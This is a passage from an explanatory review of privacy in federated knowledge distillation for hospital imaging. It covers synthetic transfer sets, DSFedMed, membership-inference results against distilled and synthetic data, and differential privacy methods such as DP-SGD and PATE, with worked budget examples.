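Before replacing the stored statistics, He and colleagues investigated which ones mattered. Matching only the deepest block of layers worked nearly as well as matching all of them, while matching early blocks barely helped. Early layers respond to textures that many classes share, and late layers to features that distinguish classes. UniDFKD therefore supplies information about the classes directly. A language model writes 200 descriptions of each class, and a text encoder converts them into numbers that steer every layer of the generator. Another loss pushes the evidence for the class towards the middle of the image, where photographers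 usually put their subject.

Both additions could work less well on scans. The text encoder learned from captioned images, so it may represent rare growths poorly, and a growth is not usually in the middle of a scan. On CIFAR-10, pushing the evidence towards the edges instead lowered average accuracy from 94.29% to 90.67%, so a wrong assumption about position does some harm. The descriptions are less essential, since the CIFAR-10 transformer still reached 92.69% without them.

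A server can also use an image generator that somebody else has trained. *PRISM* (2025) makes its transfer sets with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, and uses 140,000 generated images for the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Such a method is data-free only in that it doesn't use the teacher's data, since Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of real images.

At the other extreme, a simple program can draw the images by fixed rules. *IDeaL* (2026) tested "dead leaves" images, which are made of randomly overlapping shapes. Students distilled on 100,000 of them averaged 65.6% over 15 classification tasks, about the same as the 65.3% for students distilled on 1,000 real photographs. The drawings contain no patient data, but the teacher's outputs for them could still contain some.

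Segmentation is harder for these methods because its target is a map of the whole image instead of a single class. A useful synthetic abdominal scan needs a plausible arrangement of organs, which the stored statistics can't provide because batch normalisation averages over all positions and so discards location. He's and Mukherjee's groups tested only classification. For segmentation, the arrangement usually has to come from elsewhere, such as real outlines drawn by radiologists.

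### Synthetic images in a federation

After each round of federated averaging, the server could apply deep inversion to the shared network. This needs no further data from the hospitals and works with secure aggregation, since the server uses only the averaged network. However, the averaged statistics can misrepresent the pooled data. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 at one hospital and 2 at another, with a variance of 1 at both. Averaging gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, but the variance of the pooled data is 2 because the hospitals' means differ. The averages describe the pooled data less accurately as the data become more uneven across hospitals.

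The server can instead train a generator on the separate client networks, as FedFTG does, relying for each class mainly on the clients whose data include it. This helps when only one hospital has seen a certain type of growth. As with FedDF, however, the server needs access to each client's network, which rules out secure aggregation.

A third approach is to train the generator on real images inside the hospitals. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The hospitals can train such a generator separately or together, but it may memorise private images.

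Of the 51 studies Freire and colleagues reviewed, 22 used proxy sets from trained generators or deep inversion, 14 used other synthetic data, such as altered or condensed examples, and 3 combined several sources. These make up the 77% that did not rely only on an existing public set. GANs were the most common technique, used in 13 studies. Only 3 studies used diffusion models, which turn noise into images over many steps. Only 1 used deep inversion, which Freire and colleagues attribute to the computation each inverted image takes and the lack of variety among the images.

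Most of these studies used few clients. The median was 10, the range was 2 to 179, and only five studies had more than 50. This is a serious weakness for methods meant for phones, but it matters less for a group of five hospitals. The choice of datasets is a bigger concern for the hospitals, because 17 studies used MNIST and 14 used CIFAR-10, while only one or two used images on the scale of ImageNet. Forty-three studies claimed that better proxy data improves the final model, but only 14 supported this with a controlled comparison or a correlation.

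The results are also hard to check. None of the 51 studies released all of its synthetic data, two released part of it, and 11 released their code. Another group repeating an experiment would therefore have to generate a new proxy set and couldn't tell whether a different result came from the method or the images.

One-shot methods reduce the exchange to a single upload. In FedSD2C, which the review describes, each client selects its most informative examples, condenses and alters them, and sends the result to the server. On a very uneven split of Tiny-ImageNet, FedSD2C reached 26.83% accuracy, compared with 14.35% for the best competing one-shot method. It used about 4% of the traffic needed to share weights. Its accuracy is still too low for most uses, and the uploaded images derive directly from private ones.

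### DSFedMed: generated scans for segmentation

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DSFedMed*, used diffusion to make medical images for segmentation. Their system trains a large network on the server, Meta's SAM, and a small one on the clients, TinySAM. It works as follows:

1. Each client takes Stable Diffusion and trains an add-on, ControlNet, on its private images and their outlines. The add-on learns to produce an image that fits a given outline.
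2. Each client sends its ControlNet to the server, which uses it to generate images from outlines. Every generated image therefore comes with a label for each pixel.
3. The clients train TinySAM on their real images by federated averaging, while the server trains SAM on the generated ones.
4. The server has SAM and TinySAM learn from each other on the generated images.

For the last step, the server gives each image a score and keeps those with the highest:

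$$s_i = -\lambda\,L_i^{\text{label}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_i^{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is SAM's error against the outline, and the second is the difference between the two networks' outputs. An image scores well if SAM segments it correctly but TinySAM's output still differs from SAM's. This selection roughly halved distillation time and improved accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five collections: eye photographs, prostate MRI scans, microscope images of cell nuclei, photographs of skin lesions, and CT and MRI scans of livers. FedSAM shares the whole of SAM among the clients, FedMSA shares only small trainable parts of it, and FedTinySAM uses TinySAM without the server's large network:

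| Method | Mean Dice | Total traffic | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSAM | 81.0% | 71.5 GB | 0.118 s |
| FedMSA | 81.1% | 11.2 GB | 0.127 s |
| FedTinySAM | 79.1% | 7.8 GB | 0.015 s |
| DSFedMed | 82.9% | 8.9 GB | 0.015 s |

DSFedMed's main result is a Dice score about 2 points higher than FedSAM's, with 88% less traffic and 87% less time per image. These savings come from using a small network on the clients, which FedTinySAM also does. Compared with FedMSA, DSFedMed saves only about a fifth of the traffic. The accuracy gain comes from the generated images, which raise TinySAM's mean Dice by almost 4 points and use an extra 1.2 GB. Ordinary one-way distillation on these images gives a Dice score of 80.8%, and selection and mutual learning add the other 2 points.

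DSFedMed did better than SAM trained on all the data in one place, which averaged 81.5%. Zhang and colleagues call SAM's result a ceiling, but DSFedMed exceeded it, so SAM's training settings may not have been the best possible. Generated images helped even when they were poor imitations of real ones. On a standard measure of distance from real images, the generated images of nuclei scored 149 and the generated eye photographs scored 8, and TinySAM improved with both.

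DSFedMed is the closest example of what the five hospitals want, but it has not settled the privacy question. The server generates images from outlines sampled from each client's local set, so real outlines of patients' organs apparently reach the server. The server also needs each hospital's ControlNet separately, so secure aggregation can't hide these generators, which have trained on private scans. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could recover anything from the generators, the images or the finished network.

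### Finding members through synthetic images

Freire and colleagues found formal differential privacy in only 4 of the 51 studies. Many of the others assume that a student is safe if it was never trained on a real example. Zhao and Zhang tested this assumption with the likelihood-ratio attack in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025).

They deliberately gave wrong labels to 500 CIFAR-10 images and included each one in the training data of half of their 32 shadow models. A network can learn that a certain picture of a cat is a "truck" only by memorising it, so these images stand in for the people most at risk, such as a patient with a very unusual scan. The attacker could query only the finished model. The table shows how many of the mislabelled images the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

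| Training method | Test accuracy | Members identified | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 100% | 1.0× |
| Data-free distillation | 92.09% | 43.38% | 2.9× |
| Differentially private, for accuracy | 90.36% | 9.31% | 1.9× |
| Differentially private, for privacy | 83.26% | 0.40% | 0.4× |
| Images from a fine-tuned diffusion model | 82.64% | 12.65% | 385.4× |

Data-free distillation more than halved the detection rate, but it still exposed over 40% of the vulnerable images. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one example, was 1.7 points less accurate and exposed fewer than a quarter as many. The rates would be much lower for typical images, which a network is less likely to memorise.

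The student can learn about an image that neither it nor the generator has ever received, because the teacher stores what it has memorised in its weights, as a link between certain internal features and an answer. Suppose a hospital's data include a malignant scan that looks healthy. The teacher learns to link the scan's unusual combination of features to the answer "malignant". Many different images can produce nearly the same combination, so a synthetic image may produce it without resembling the scan. The teacher then gives the memorised answer, and the student copies it, much as Hinton's student learned about 3s from other digits.

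Zhao and Zhang found one such synthetic image. Its visual similarity to a mislabelled private image was only 0.17, on a scale where 1 means identical, but the correlation between the two images' logits was almost 0.999. The correlation alone is weak evidence that memorised answers reach the student, because each image has only ten logits and any image the teacher confidently classifies as a truck may have similar ones. The detection rate of 43% is much stronger evidence.

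The diffusion result depends on how the model makes the images. Zhao and Zhang fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the private data. The attack succeeded when the model altered private images and kept their labels, but did hardly better than guessing when the model generated images from text alone. Mislabelled images are a poor test of the text version, however, because generating from text discards the link between a picture and its wrong label. The model could still reproduce a rare, correctly labelled scan. DSFedMed's method lies between the two, since it generates images from outlines that may belong to real patients.

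### Attacks on distilled datasets

Dataset distillation condenses a training set into a small set of synthetic images, which the hospitals could upload. Its privacy depends heavily on the images it starts from. Zhao and Zhang made 1,000 synthetic images per class with a method called distribution matching. Starting from private images gave 84.33% accuracy and exposed 18.02% of the mislabelled training images. Starting from noise lowered accuracy to 72.52% and the share exposed to 0.24%.

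Almost all the leakage affected the private images used as starting points. The attack identified 88.89% of those, but only 0.16% of the rest. A low detection rate can also be misleading. Another method makes a network trained on the synthetic images follow the same training path as one trained on the real data. The attack identified only 1.51% of members with this method, but the synthetic images looked almost identical to the private ones, so anyone could have recognised them without an attack. Starting from public images of the same classes avoided both problems and gave 80.42% accuracy.

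Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, attacked the synthetic set instead of a model trained on it. Their attacker downloads the set, trains a network on it and tracks how the loss falls during training. In about 80% of cases, the attacker can use this to identify which of 20 combinations of network design and distillation method the owner used. The attacker then trains a close copy of the owner's network and looks for signs of membership in all its layers.

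On CIFAR-10, this attack identified up to 77.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Synthetic sets that produced more accurate networks generally leaked more. With 100 images per class from an older method, networks reached 55% to 58% accuracy and the attack found 3% to 13% of members. With 1,000 images per class from DATM, one of the best methods, networks reached 79% to 83% accuracy and the attack found 71% to 78% of members. On CIFAR-100, the attack found at most about 30% of members for DATM.

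These rates are far above the 1.29% of members that Zhao and Zhang identified with DATM, partly because Chen and colleagues used the inner layers of the copied network. In one comparison, leaving those layers out reduced the detection rate from 53.1% to 3.3%. But their set-up may also have made the task too easy. The attacker's reference data included a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, labelled as members although the distillation hadn't used it. It also included images from CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs. The attack may therefore have learned partly to tell the two collections apart.

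Even if the true rate is much lower, a hospital that uploads a distilled set gives the server everything this attacker needs except the reference images. Freire and colleagues consider it uncontroversial to release synthetic proxy sets, because such sets are made to be shared. That is reasonable for images drawn by fixed rules, but a set condensed from private scans needs testing before release. Chen and colleagues suggest adding noise while training the network used to make the distilled set, but expect this to make the set less useful.

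## Differential privacy: a limit that can be proved

Testing a student against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, sets a limit that holds for every attack, whatever the attacker already knows. It requires random noise somewhere between the private data and the released result, so that the result would have been almost as likely without any one person's data.

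### What ε and δ mean

Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in a single scan. A procedure $M$, such as training a network, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget ε limits how much one scan can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failures of that limit. It should be far below one divided by the number of patients, because a procedure that published one random scan out of 10,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/10,000.

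For membership inference, let $S$ be all the results that lead an attacker to answer "member". The left side is then the share of members the attacker identifies, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. The table assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1% and δ = 0.00001. The last column ignores δ and shows how sure an attacker who began at 50% could become:

| ε | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Most members any attack can identify | Highest certainty |
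|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.17% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of members at this false-positive rate against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. A budget above about 4.4 therefore doesn't rule out an attack this successful. Real attacks usually succeed much less often than the limit allows, so a large budget may still protect patients, but the proof no longer shows that it does.

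### What the student inherits

Any calculation on a differentially private result keeps the same ε and δ, as long as it doesn't use the private data again. This property is called post-processing. It holds for the same reason that a student can't reveal more about the private data than its teacher if it learns about that data only through the teacher. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) states the rule for randomized calculations, which include training a student.

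If the hospitals train their teacher with differential privacy, the server can distil it into any number of students without further privacy loss. The transfer set can be public photographs, random noise or images synthesised from the teacher's weights. Jagielski and colleagues suggest protecting the teacher this way because distillation has no privacy guarantee of its own.

The transfer set must not be private, though. If the student trains on the hospitals' scans, it uses private data a second time, and the privacy budget has to cover that use too.

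### Every release uses some of the budget

Two releases with a budget of 1 each can together reveal as much as one release with a budget of 2. Adding the budgets always gives a valid limit, but it overstates the privacy loss from many releases, because the noise is unlikely to favour the attacker every time. The total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, as *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026) notes.

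Researchers often keep count with Rényi differential privacy, a related measure whose costs add up without this waste, and convert the total to ε at the end. Suppose each release adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise whose standard deviation is σ times the largest effect one record can have. After $T$ releases, the conversion gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{T}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

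With σ = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the privacy loss ε is 0.48 for one release and 5.3 for 100, whereas simple addition would give 48. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) uses this tighter accounting across rounds of federated averaging. Better accounting allows longer training, but a federation still has to limit its number of rounds.

### Noise in the teacher's training

The standard way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It changes each training step as follows:

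1. Pick a random batch of examples and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Shorten every gradient that is longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise, and divide by the batch size.
4. Update the weights with the result.

In the notation of *Private Speech Classification without Collapse* (2026), where $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$ and $\mathcal{B}$ is the batch, the update is

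$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\left(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}} g_i \cdot \min\Big\{1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big\} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is and one of length 4 is scaled down to length 1. Without this clipping, one odd scan could change the weights by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise could hide its effect. But unusual scans tend to have the largest gradients, so clipping also makes the model learn rare conditions more slowly.

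The noise can easily be larger than the signal. For ResNet-18, which has about 11.2 million weights, noise with σ = 1 has a total length of about 3,350$C$, while 256 clipped gradients add up to at most 256$C$. Training still works because the noise points in a new direction at every step and mostly cancels out, while the useful part of the gradient stays in a similar direction. Larger batches and fewer trainable weights both help.

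DP-SGD protected vulnerable images better than data-free distillation in Zhao and Zhang's comparison, but the two are difficult to combine. DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each example, and batch normalisation mixes the examples in a batch, so *Private Speech Classification without Collapse* uses teachers without batch normalisation layers. Such teachers have no stored statistics for DeepInversion to match.

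### Private distillation of language models

Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, compared three private ways to train a model that assigns diagnostic codes to hospital discharge summaries. They used 44,778 real summaries and the 50 most common codes. The final model always had 1 billion parameters. In the distillation method, they trained two 3-billion-parameter teachers with DP-SGD and gave each half the budget. One teacher wrote synthetic summaries and the other supplied logits for them. The student never used a real summary, so it inherited the teachers' combined guarantee. The table gives F1 scores:

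| Training method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on the small model | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Synthetic summaries only | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |
| Distillation from private teachers | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |

The same small model scored 0.521 without privacy protection. Distillation was the best private method at the two larger budgets, but its scores were still more than a third lower than that. At ε = 2, splitting the budget left both teachers too noisy, and training the small model directly worked better.

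Dufour and Duncan also ran membership attacks, which did no better than guessing against the private models. This is weak evidence of protection, because the attacks did only slightly better than guessing against the unprotected model (an AUC of 0.565, compared with 0.5 for guessing).

Sometimes the teacher is public and the text for distillation is private, as when a hospital adapts a general model to its own reports. The noise then belongs in the student's training. Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *DP-OPD*, combined DP-SGD with on-policy distillation. They distilled GPT-2 Large into a model about a ninth of its size, using restaurant and business reviews from Yelp or abstracts of patents as the private data. The table gives perplexity at ε = 2. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens, so lower is better:

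| Method | Where the noise goes | Reviews | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student without a teacher | Student | 48.12 | 41.80 |
| Ordinary distillation | Teacher and student | 46.16 | 41.20 |
| Synthetic text from a private teacher | Teacher | 44.15 | 32.43 |
| DP-OPD | Student | 41.68 | 30.63 |

Khadem and colleagues took the first three rows from an earlier paper. On patents, their result varied from 30.63 to 34.31 when they changed one setting of their own loss, so their lead over synthetic text depends on tuning. The teacher's answers use no privacy budget because they stay inside the training process. But a hospital would have to run the teacher itself, because sending private prompts to an outside company would disclose them before any noise was added.

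### PATE: noise in the teachers' votes

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) adds the noise to the teachers' answers and leaves their training alone. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, described the method:

1. Divide the private data into separate parts and train one teacher on each.
2. For an unlabelled public input, count the teachers' votes for each class.
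3. Add random noise to each count, and label the input with the class that then has the most votes.
4. Train a student on the public inputs and release only the student.

If $n_j(x)$ is the number of votes for class $j$, the label is

$$f(x) = \arg\max_j \Big\{ n_j(x) + \text{Lap}\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big) \Big\}$$

where Lap(1/γ) is random noise with an average size of 1/γ. One record can affect only one teacher, so it can move only one vote from one class to another. Each label is therefore differentially private with ε = 2γ.

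Suppose 250 teachers vote on a public scan, with 180 for "clear", 50 for "benign" and 20 for "malignant". With γ = 0.05, the noise averages 20 votes in size, far less than the lead of 130, and has only about a 0.40% chance of changing the winner. If one private record turned a "clear" vote into a "benign" one, that chance would rise to 0.44%. Someone who sees the label "clear" therefore learns almost nothing about that record.

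At γ = 0.05, each label costs at most 0.1, so simple addition gives a budget of 10 for 100 labels. Papernot and colleagues reduced this to 2.04 by counting less for labels on which the teachers strongly agreed. (This figure depends on the private votes, so publishing it safely requires a little noise too.) Their results from 2016, with 250 teachers, were:

| Dataset | Labels | ε | Student | Ordinary network |
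|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 2.04 | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| House numbers | 500 | 5.04 | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| House numbers | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.66% | 92.80% |

These students also learned from about 9,000 unlabelled images from the same datasets' test sets. PATE therefore brings back the original problem, since it needs public inputs that resemble the private ones. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) adds that these inputs should not overlap with the private data. The server can't solve this by synthesising images from the teachers' weights, because PATE's teachers are not themselves protected and such images would bypass the noise.

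In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) used less of the privacy budget by withholding labels when the teachers disagreed or when the student already predicted the right answer with high confidence. With this change and Gaussian noise, they kept ε at about 1 on a character-recognition task with 150 classes. For the hospitals, the scans left unlabelled would probably include many of the unusual ones.

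### Ten hospitals instead of 250 teachers

PATE suits a federation because the data is already split among hospitals, and each can train one teacher. But with ten hospitals, a similar vote would be 7, 2 and 1, a lead of only five votes. With noise of average size 20, the right answer would still win only about 40% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

To make the label as reliable as it was with 250 teachers, the noise would have to be 26 times smaller. Each label could then use as much as 2.6 of the privacy budget instead of 0.1, so a few labels would exhaust any meaningful budget. This is a problem for most research in the field, since the median study in Freire and colleagues' review had ten clients. The five hospitals in the running example would do even worse.

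They could instead divide their 10,000 scans among 250 teachers, but 40 scans each are unlikely to be enough to train a useful teacher. The MNIST teachers had 240 images each for a much easier task, and on average got only 83.86% of the test images right.

Even with many hospitals taking part, the protection limits what the student can learn about rare diseases. If only one hospital has seen a certain growth, the other hospitals' teachers will outvote its teacher, and the student won't learn to recognise the growth. Any method that hides a whole hospital's contribution has this effect, because knowledge that comes from one hospital alone would reveal that it took part.

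### Noise in the clients' predictions

In methods such as FedMD, a hospital can add noise to its predictions before sending them. The amount depends on how far one scan could change all the predictions together. *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* (2025) gives the usual rule for Gaussian noise, where Δ is the largest possible change:

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta\,\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

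If a network switches from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in another on a single image, its probabilities for that image move a distance of √2. If this happens on all of 5,000 public images, the total distance is $\sqrt{5{,}000 \times 2} = 100$. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to these probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, then needs a standard deviation of about 485. Averaging over five hospitals reduces it only to about 217.

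One scan would never change a real network that much, but nobody can prove a useful smaller limit for ordinary training. It makes more sense for each hospital to train its network with DP-SGD. By the post-processing property, the privacy guarantee then covers all the network's predictions, however many images the server chooses. In FedMD, however, the clients train on their private data again every round, so each round uses more of the privacy budget.

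Studies that add small amounts of noise to predictions often give no budget. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, tested two such defences with ten clients. They also had the server copy one client's network by distilling from its logits, averaged over the last few rounds:

| Private images | Noise | Client's accuracy | Accuracy of the server's copy |
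|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | None | 83.43% | 83.79% |
| Handwritten characters | Gaussian | 74.68% | 74.79% |
| Handwritten characters | Laplace | 75.65% | 75.53% |
| House numbers | None | 71.11% | 71.25% |
| House numbers | Gaussian | 65.89% | 65.61% |
| House numbers | Laplace | 65.22% | 67.64% |

The noise lowered the accuracy of the client's network by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the server's copy was still about as accurate as that network. Without an ε, we can't tell from these results whether the noise protected individual records. The server's success doesn't settle the question, because differential privacy isn't designed to stop anyone from copying what a network does.

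Wan and colleagues' defence, FedLP, adds noise only to the logit of the class where noise most disrupts copying. On handwritten characters, it lost about 8 points less accuracy than the other defences for the same protection against copying. It has no differential privacy guarantee because it leaves the other classes' logits unchanged.

*Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) states its privacy budgets, and its method needs no public images. The server generates synthetic images and sends them to the clients with the student's predictions. Each client works out how those predictions should change to match its own teacher, limits the size of the change, adds noise and sends back the result. With five clients, unevenly split data and a stated ε of 10, the student reached 71.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared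 with 53.56% for FedDF, which adds no noise.

These budgets need checking before anyone relies on them. The method limits each change to a length β and adds noise in proportion to β, so β should cancel out of the privacy calculation. In the paper's theorem, however, the main part of ε shrinks with β², and the experiments set β to 0.005 or less. If the noise formula is right, the true budgets could be much larger than the stated ones.

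### One scan, one patient or one hospital

The definition compares datasets that differ in one unit, and the choice of unit matters as much as ε. DP-SGD normally protects one training example. A patient with five scans then has a weaker guarantee, because the budgets for the scans add up. If ε is 2 per scan, it is 10 for the patient, which guarantees almost no privacy. Dufour and Duncan clipped the gradient of each discharge summary, so patients with several hospital stays also have a weaker guarantee.

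Hospitals can protect patients rather than individual scans by combining all of a patient's scans into one gradient before clipping it. In PATE, they can put all of a patient's scans in the same teacher's training set. Neither measure covers someone treated at two hospitals unless the hospitals can match that person's records.

Client-level privacy protects a hospital's whole dataset. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2025) defines it in terms of adding or removing all of one client's data. In federated averaging, each client's update is clipped as a whole, and the noise must be large enough to hide any one update. Averaging divides that noise by the number of clients, so it reduces the noise far less with five hospitals than with 1,000 phones.

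Client-level privacy therefore suits phones, where one client is usually one person. The hospitals' membership of the federation is probably public, so they need to protect patients instead. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) similarly protects individual records at industrial sites without hiding which sites take part.

The hospitals also have to decide who adds the noise. If the server adds it after averaging, they must trust the server with their exact updates. If each hospital adds enough noise to protect its own update, they don't have to trust the server, but the average becomes noisier. With secure aggregation, each hospital can add a fifth of the required variance before masking its update, so the server can recover only the total, which has the full amount of noise. The protection weakens if hospitals work together, because they can subtract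 their own noise.

### What federated studies report

Freire and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, 4 of which used formal differential privacy. One of the 4 relied on fake identifiers without a fixed privacy budget. The stated values of ε ranged from 0.5 to 10. Ignoring δ, one unit of data can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely when ε is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when ε is 10.

The studies were also inconsistent in how they reported δ and added up the privacy loss from repeated releases. An ε of 2 for one round is a much weaker guarantee than an ε of 2 for the whole of training, and an ε per scan is weaker than the same ε per patient. To compare two methods, hospitals would need to know these details and whether the guarantee covers only the final student or everything the server receives during training.
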